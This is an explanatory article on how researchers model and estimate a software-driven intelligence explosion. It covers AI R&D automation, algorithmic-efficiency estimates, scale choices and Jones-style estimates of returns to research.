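# Predicting a Software-Driven Intelligence Explosion: Theories, Resource Constraints and Research Programmes

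## What a software-driven intelligence explosion is

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve the algorithms, data and methods used to build their successors, while the stock of computer chips and the number of human researchers stay the same. The acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps getting faster without any outside push. Computer scientists have speculated about machines that design better machines since at least the 1950s. The subject has become more practical now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. Economists have begun to work out the conditions under which such an explosion would occur, but the quantities involved are hard to measure.

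### What goes into an AI model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a huge collection of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares the model's guess at each next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Later stages reward the model for solving problems correctly or for giving answers that people prefer. All this takes data, computation (known as "compute") and people. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building a model into engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next).

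AI companies use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training compute goes into models that the company will release or use. Experimental compute tests ideas, for instance by training many small models to see whether a change helps before trying it in a full-size run. Inference compute runs models, either for customers or, more relevant here, as automated researchers. The same chip can often serve any of these purposes, but only one at a time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. In that estimate, the other 90 per cent went to experiments, which include any training whose results did not directly enter a public product. They found no public data on the share used to run automated researchers.

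Hardware progress means more or better chips, and software progress is everything else. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes in software the model's structure, the training algorithm, techniques for obtaining good data, and "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in a team. GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 with more compute, so most of that advance falls outside software. ChatGPT was a software advance because it came from adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a conversation. Data doesn't fit neatly into either category, because adding more text of the same sort counts as scaling up, while a new way of making better text is a software advance.

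Software progress is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By their figures, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying efficiency by physical compute gives "effective compute", so a company that makes its methods ten times as efficient gains as much effective compute as one that keeps its old methods and buys ten times as many chips. Algorithmic efficiency misses a good deal of software progress, because some advances let a model do things that no earlier model did, however much compute it used.

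### Once round the loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and has just trained a model that can do AI research as well as a human expert. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so the chips used for training can now run many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the hardware behind a frontier training run could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands. These copies propose changes to the training method, write the code, test the changes on small models and keep what works. The company then uses the improved method to train a successor on the same chips. The chips can run more copies if the successor needs less compute, and each copy does better research if the successor is more capable. Either way, the company gains research capacity without adding chips or employees, and it can use that capacity to repeat the process.

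Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate the size of the initial AI workforce. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow a factor of ten either way. The weakest part of the estimate is the 500,000-token figure, because it measures how much text models produced in those runs rather than how much they would need to produce to equal a top researcher. Chan and colleagues also assume that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than present ones. Forethought considers a less favourable case, in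 which an early system must "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, though later efficiency gains would reduce the computing power needed.

The feedback loop can run with people still in it, but it is weaker if they choose the problems or check the results, because better AI then speeds up only part of each cycle. The fixed stock of chips is also a simplification, used to show whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. In reality, companies keep buying hardware, and AI that earns money or designs chips creates further feedback loops.

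### Why chips are slower

AI already helps to design chips, so the same loop could run through hardware, but it would be much slower because a better design is of little use until a factory can make it. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, who heads the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, said that developing a new chip technology, building the capacity and raising output to full volume now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts." Building a factory takes two to three of those years, according to remarks by Wei that the industry site SemiWiki reported. Volume production then begins some time after construction ends. In April, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told investors that construction of the second Arizona factory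 was complete and that volume production there would begin in the second half of 2027.

A new model, by contrast, is a file, so it can start work as a researcher almost as soon as its training ends. Training is the slow stage. Chan and colleagues put long runs at three months or more, though some improvements, such as better scaffolding or extra training on an existing model, don't require training a new model from scratch. If each cycle of improvement took three months, twenty cycles would fit into five years, the minimum time TSMC needs for one new technology.

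The world's stock of AI chips has still been growing quickly, about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But that growth comes from factories that companies planned years ago, and a sudden jump in the quality of AI research could do little to speed it up.

### The step that Good's argument skips

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The abstract adds that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones. In a passage that Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes at length,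 Good wrote that the first would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the new machine may be only slightly better, or may take a long time to design. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, as has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same pace of progress has taken more and more research labour. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good's argument, and add that the loop may also run short of some other input.

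A toy model from Forethought illustrates the gap. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Further doublings raise that number to four, then eight. Only the number of papers needed for each further doubling varies.

| Papers needed for each new doubling | First three doublings, in papers | Time they take, in months | Result |
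|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many as the last | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows down |
| Twice as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| One and a half times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates, reaching infinity after 8 months |

In every row, machines improve machines, as Good supposed, and research gets harder. Only the last row shows an explosion. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of research grows faster or slower than the workforce, which Good's premises don't specify.

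### Growth rates and elasticities

Exponential growth, shown in the middle row, means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If software efficiency starts at 100 and doubles each year, it goes to 200, 400 and 800. The yearly gain rises from 100 to 400, but the growth rate stays at 100 per cent. People often describe this as an explosion, but the acceleration that matters here is a rise in the growth rate itself, which makes the doublings come closer together.

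Economists use elasticities to measure how strongly one part of the loop drives another. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs unchanged. Suppose that one per cent more efficiency yields two per cent more capability, and that one per cent more capability yields 0.3 per cent more discoveries a month. The two elasticities are 2 and 0.3. Effects along a chain multiply, so one per cent more efficiency yields about 0.6 per cent more discoveries a month by this route. There may be other routes, such as old discoveries making new ones easier or harder to find, and the total effect is the sum across routes. Growth accelerates if this total exceeds one, which is the threshold for the returns to research discussed below.

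### Four ideas that go by similar names

"Recursive self-improvement" is the loosest term in use. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues point out that others apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. That would include ordinary computer chips, because engineers use them to design new ones. Still others want it to imply acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase in their title but narrower terms in their analysis.

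Full automation of AI research is close to what Anthropic means. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. This definition concerns only ability and cost, so companies might still employ people for years afterwards because of regulation or slow adoption. Progress can also slow down even when research is fully automated, as in the first row of the table.

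Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a situation in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without growth in any outside input, such as human labour or training compute. Human researchers can still be involved, as long as their number does not need to grow. The acceleration may also be temporary. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential can improve by at most a factor of two, and a burst of progress that depends on such gains will end when they run out.

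A still stronger condition is that growth reaches infinity in finite time, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve the name "intelligence explosion" for this. Accelerating growth does not always meet this condition. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and keep halving, infinitely many of them fit into 24 months. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), each is still shorter than the last, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. No real process could follow the first pattern to its end because, as Chan and colleagues observe, some problems must be solved one after another and hardware can only run so fast. An equation that predicts infinite growth by a certain date will therefore stop describing the world before that date.

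Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The acceleration can come through hardware, software or both, so the software-driven kind is a special case. Unlike the mathematical definition, theirs concerns how much happens in how short a time, whatever the shape of the curve. It better fits the reasons people care about the subject, though they concede that it is hard to make precise. They also state that an explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration.

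That last claim looks too strong. Forethought works through a case in which AI software doubles in one month when full automation arrives, compared with an estimated six months in 2025, and each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. The doublings then take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but the five doublings take about 300 days in total, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. For most of that first year, outside observers might have trouble telling such a jump from the start of an explosion. The size of the initial jump and whether growth then speeds up or slows down therefore have to be forecast separately.

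## What a predictive theory would have to explain

Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. None was, but nobody could use the failure to improve his argument, because it contained no measured quantity to correct. A predictive theory needs named variables, measurable parameters, and forecasts that can turn out wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues begin to specify the variables and parameters. They connect algorithmic efficiency, AI capability, human labour, data, and the compute used for training, experiments and inference. For each connection, they list the data that exist and the data that companies would have to publish. The gaps are large. For instance, estimates of the compute behind individual models have been uncertain since 2024. Companies hold much of the missing data and are reluctant to release it. The evaluation group METR had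 unusual access to Anthropic when writing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to records of AI capability and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. But these curves don't explain what causes capabilities to grow. All the data come from years in which companies were adding chips and staff, and a software-driven explosion would by definition happen without either. A theory of such an explosion has to separate the effects of inputs that have so far grown together.

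In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) counts a model that eventually breaks down as successful if it fits a large part of the trajectory much better than equally simple rivals and explains why growth is so fast. That seems reasonable if the modeller says beforehand where the model should stop working, because otherwise its defenders can excuse any failed forecast.

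### How fast software has improved

Mainly, a theory would have to reproduce the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho collected estimates of this fall and added his own guess.

The most widely used figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell about threefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also used a statistical model, but their data include some of the gains from later stages of training. Cunningham and colleagues quote the 2025 result as 3.5-fold a year, while Ho lists it as threefold.

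*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, puts results from many tests on one capability scale. Its main statistical model gives an estimate of sixfold a year. An alternative regression gives 20-fold, and a direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gives about tenfold. Changing the method within this paper changes the estimate by more than the difference between its main result and the 2024 figure.

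Ho's own best guess in 2026 was tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, though he said the number might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) | Statistical model of pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95% interval) | Statistical model, mostly of pretraining |
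| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× (95% intervals across model families) | Statistical model on a shared capability scale |
| Ho (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) | Judgement after reviewing other estimates |

Over five years, a threefold yearly gain makes software 243 times as efficient, and a tenfold gain makes it 100,000 times as efficient. The difference is smaller in doublings, the unit that matters for the feedback loop. A threefold gain is about 1.6 doublings a year, and a tenfold gain is about 3.3.

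### Why the estimates disagree

One common way to measure efficiency gains is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to show how fast the requirement fell. Few models sit near any one level, so the timing of individual releases can dominate the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give an implausible 244-million-fold gain.

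Statistical models extract more information from the same data, but they require more assumptions. Ho concedes that one of his papers in effect assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate much higher or lower, perhaps as much as nine times lower.

Studies also differ in which models they compare. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model had already reached fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on Scher's post on the forum LessWrong objected that some of the earlier models, such as Grok 3 and the Llama models, had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so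 almost any competent successor would look like a large advance on them. The objection is a strong one for a theory of an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop depends on how fast the best methods improve, and Scher's rate also includes the gap between the best methods and worse ones.

Measuring against a fixed, old target gives a much lower rate, such as the 2.5-fold a year for matching GPT-2. Some techniques also help more in larger training runs, so the measured gain depends on the scale at which models are compared. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which the same year's gain is about threefold at the new model's scale and 2.5-fold at the old model's scale.

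Mistakes about training compute may have made the estimates of software progress too low. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Outsiders had assumed far more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on Kaplan's post. If they overestimated compute by more for recent models than for older ones, they attributed to compute some gains that came from software, and so underestimated software progress.

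Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that algorithms mattered less than added compute over the preceding decade. Kaplan's statement doesn't contradict this, since it concerns a later period. His statement carries weight because he knows what Anthropic's models cost to train, but people outside the company lack that information and can't easily check it.

Several sources agree on three- to fourfold a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. One is an Epoch AI estimate of training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third covers open models and adjusts for falling hardware prices. In a more direct comparison, Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training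 compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The evidence supports "several-fold a year" but is too weak to settle any question that depends on the difference between threefold and tenfold.

### Five things to explain

A predictive theory would have to explain why efficiency rose at a roughly constant rate, at least until the faster progress of 2026, while the inputs to research grew quickly. By figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If new ideas had been as easy to find as old ones, these growing inputs should have made efficiency rise ever faster. Perhaps ideas became harder to find, and the extra researchers only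 offset the difficulty. Or perhaps much of the gain came from using existing ideas with more compute. Both explanations fit the past record, but they lead to different predictions. If labour was the limit, millions of AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. If much of the gain depended on growing compute, progress on that fixed stock could slow down however many researchers there were.

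A theory also has to explain where the gains came from. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet Ho points out that their algorithms are not very different. He suspects that most of the gain came from better data. Companies now filter their training text heavily, and they buy so much new material that one supplier, Surge AI, has made more than a billion dollars in revenue. They also train models on the output of other models. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the larger model BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute.

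Gains of this last kind require someone to train the larger model first. Imitation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but does not give the same company access to a new one, so a theory that counts it as ordinary efficiency will overstate how fast the frontier can move with a fixed supply of chips. Small-scale tests of individual innovations also leave much of the progress in algorithms unexplained. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a tenfold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and they attribute the gap largely to techniques whose benefit grows with compute.

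A predictive theory must separately explain how gains in efficiency translate into gains in capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. They infer from existing studies that a one per cent increase in efficiency raises the exponential of the index by about 6.5 per cent, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. This assumes that better software has the same effect as more training compute.

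How much software progress an efficiency figure captures depends on which part of training it covers. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for such things as solving problems. Faisal reports Kaplan's example of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose losses are nearly identical. On Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Pretraining loss alone would therefore show almost no software progress between GPT-4o and o3.

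A predictive theory would also have to explain when help from AI starts to speed up research as a whole. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only about 1.15 to 1.2 times. The speed-up shrinks because engineering is only one part of research labour, labour is one input alongside experimental compute, and better algorithms make up perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress. A large increase in AI-written code may therefore barely speed up progress until AI can also do the work that had been holding research back. A useful theory would identify that work and predict how much faster research becomes once AI takes it over.

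Finally, a predictive theory would have to explain where the process stops. Ord lists several possible limits. Even the best possible neural network might perform far worse than some other kind of algorithm given the same compute. The available training data lack information about many skills, especially those that people cannot easily put into words. Progress could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI systems that began it. Growth might also reach a maximum speed before it reaches a maximum level, for instance because each cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time. Without an estimate of these limits, a forecast of an explosion is compatible with either a tenfold or a millionfold improvement in software.

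### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Forecasts of capability also depend on the scale used to measure it. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so a claim that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, partly reflects the chosen measure.

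Chess shows the problem well, because it has two good scales. Players' strengths can be defined so that the ratio between them gives the odds of one beating the other. The familiar Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, adjusted so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose that a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points a year. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

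| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the program's Elo rating rises linearly, its odds of winning rise exponentially, and its share of games won soon levels off. Ord observes that people often contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally have called the chess progress exponential.

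The choice of scale matters for any model that relates the speed of progress to the present level of capability. If a quantity grows in proportion to its size, its logarithm grows by a fixed amount each year. Given the same systems and dates, a modeller who measures capability by the quantity itself will find that better systems make faster progress, while one who uses the logarithm will find that the level makes no difference.

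### An infinity that changes little

Even infinite growth can result from the choice of scale. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which is the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system does one task an hour and fails at 10 per cent of them, so it makes a mistake every ten hours on average. Each month the failure rate falls by one percentage point. After five months the system fails every 20 hours on average, after eight months every 50, and after nine every 100. After ten months it doesn't fail at all, so the mean time between failures is infinite.

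Even when reliability rises by a constant one percentage point a month, from 90 to 100 per cent, a graph of the mean time between failures looks like an intelligence explosion. If M is this mean time in hours and t is the time in months, then M = 100/(10 − t), and M grows at the rate M²/100. Each doubling of M makes it grow four times as fast. Modellers use this kind of equation to produce infinite growth by a finite date.

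Ord calls such cases coordinate singularities, a term from physics for infinities that come from the choice of coordinates and disappear under a better choice. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 to describe a black hole have one at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing there becomes infinite. An essential singularity, like the one at the black hole's centre, remains in any coordinates.

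The same caution applies to METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Ord considers it somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas, and another system might do the same work with much less compute. A time horizon that grows faster than exponentially is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that intelligence is exploding.

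### What survives a change of scale

Only some conclusions hold on many scales. The table below compares an open-ended measure, such as the odds of winning, with its logarithm and with a score that has a maximum, such as the percentage of games won.

| Claim on the open-ended measure | On its logarithm | On a score with a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One system is better than another | Still true | Still true |
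| Growth is exponential | Growth is linear | Growth levels off |
| The growth rate keeps rising | May be false | False sooner or later |
| Growth passes every finite level by a certain date | Still true | False |

The last row is Ord's result. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity on a certain date, the other does as well. But a rising growth rate in one doesn't guarantee a rising growth rate in the other. If capability after t years is e<sup>t²</sup>, its growth rate is 2t, which keeps increasing, while its logarithm, t², has a growth rate of 2/t, which keeps falling. This is a problem because self-sustaining acceleration means a rising growth rate, and real systems are far more likely to show one than to reach infinity.

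Algorithmic efficiency avoids part of the difficulty. Compute has a natural unit and a natural zero, so "a tenth of the compute" means the same thing to everyone who agrees on the target performance. Ord sees this as one reason recent models of the feedback loop use efficiency instead of intelligence.

Capability still links efficiency to research effort in these models, but its scale cancels out. The figure of 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability depends on how Cunningham and colleagues defined capability. If they squared their measure, the figure would double to 13, but the effect of a one per cent rise in capability on research effort would halve, because one per cent on the new scale represents half as much improvement. The product of the two effects would stay the same. The choice of scale therefore affects whether capability accelerates, but not whether efficiency does.

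Sudden changes in the pace of progress are also easier to trust than gradual ones, because an abrupt speed-up appears as a bend on every smooth scale, whereas a curve that steepens gradually on one scale may be straight on another. In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

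## The returns to research and the threshold for acceleration

Most models of a software-driven explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. An earlier model had implied that a fixed number of researchers could keep productivity growing exponentially forever, and that more researchers would make it grow faster. But over the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. Jones explained this by assuming that ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady. Applied to AI, his equation gives a condition under which progress would speed up on a fixed stock of chips once AI systems do the research.

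### From Jones's equation to a threshold

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. In Jones's model, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

The constant δ sets the overall pace of discovery. The exponent λ, known as "stepping on toes", reflects how much researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, or "fishing out", reflects how fast ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

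Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>

With a constant number of human researchers, L stays the same and the growth rate falls as A rises. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Then L is proportional to A. Writing L = kA and substituting gives

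growth rate = δk<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Each improvement in efficiency raises the growth rate if λ is greater than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. Economists usually write the condition for accelerating growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research. This agrees with the rule that the total elasticity around the loop must exceed 1, because old discoveries contribute 1 − β to that total and the larger AI workforce contributes λ.

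When λ is 1, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Forethought's toy model of AI researchers who write papers, r is about 0.6 when progress slows, 1 when it is exponential and about 1.7 when it accelerates.

### A worked example

When λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

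| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60 months | No finite time |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | 148 months | No finite time |

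If r is 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months, and if r is 1.2, they fit into about 55. No one expects efficiency to reach infinity, so the time for ten doublings is a better guide to what the model implies. That time changes smoothly as r passes through the threshold of 1, from 71 months if r is 0.95 to 52 months if r is 1.05. In the model, values of r just above and just below the threshold therefore produce similar growth for the first few years, though the paths eventually become very different.

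All these times are proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the new AI workforce is so large that the first doubling takes one month, a thousandfold gain takes about three months when r is 2, and about two years when r is 0.8. A λ below 1 makes successive doublings more equal in length but does not change the threshold.

### Estimating r from past research

No AI system has yet taken over all of AI research, so estimates of r come from periods when people did it. Suppose efficiency grew at a constant rate in such a period. In Jones's model, this requires L<sup>λ</sup> to grow as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Therefore r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

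The best-known study of this kind is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In their data, productivity in the United States grew 1.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew 5.2 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, and their own method gives about 0.32. If AI research had returns that low, progress would soon slow sharply even after full automation, with each doubling taking more than four times as long as the last.

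Software appears to give higher returns. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to be growing threefold a year, and staff and experimental compute each to be growing at about the same rate, so their r is ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1. The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure, rising to 2.1 with Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year and falling to 0.83 with the 2.5-fold rate for matching GPT-2.

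Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, had much better data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its Elo rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into efficiency gains, counting about 100 points as one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's testing platform. They then fitted Jones's equation to 255 observations, allowing for random jumps, and estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is below the threshold of 1, but the data can't rule out a value of 1.

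Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and its tests grew 23 per cent, so simple division would have given an r of 2.4. This method can overestimate r when λ is low, meaning that extra effort has little effect, and the estimated λ for Stockfish was only 0.39. If λ were zero, a large team would discover no more than a small one, so the true r would be zero. Efficiency would still rise over time, and division would wrongly attribute that rise to the team's growth.

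For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each field and used very broad prior assumptions about λ and β. The central estimates were 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for the amount of practice that reinforcement learning needs, 1.08 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.54 for SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The SAT solver estimate has a weak basis, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate of improvement from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a remark in another paper's abstract that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much as progress in hardware.

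Language models are the most relevant field. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for them at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their estimate for computer vision was 1.26. When they instead measured research effort in language models by a weighted average of the growth in OpenAI's computing and staff, they got an r of about 0.96, which is roughly half the paper-based estimate and below the threshold for acceleration.

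### Broader guesses

Forethought started from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4 for r. Its rough calculation for algorithms in general gave an r of 4, because the median type of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7 per cent a year. Forethought also argued that studies of training efficiency leave out better scaffolding and faster ways of running a model, which multiply the gains from better training and might double r. It argued that they also leave out new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency, which might double r again.

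The result depends heavily on those two adjustments, which are judgements. Without them, the figure for computer vision would be 1.4, with a range that extends below 1. Forethought also lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments than the historical trend would have provided. It cites Tom Davidson's earlier estimate that r has been about 7 for computer hardware in support of high values, but adds that this estimate may be too high.

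Davidson and Houlden later chose a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, for the simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58 per cent of it above 1, very close to the 60 per cent chance of acceleration they report. That estimate therefore mostly restates the range they chose and should carry no more weight than the evidence for that range.

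| Field or study | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity (Bloom and colleagues) | Spending divided by wages | 0.32 | – |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | Tests run per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (Erdil and colleagues) | Published authors | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision (Erdil and colleagues) | Published authors | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
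| Reinforcement learning (Erdil and colleagues) | Published authors | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (Erdil and colleagues) | Published authors | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | Published papers | 1.26 | – |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Leading AI companies (Cunningham and colleagues) | Staff and experimental compute | 1 | – |
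| AI software (Forethought) | Judgement from several fields | – | 1 to 4 |
| AI software (Davidson and Houlden) | Judgement | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

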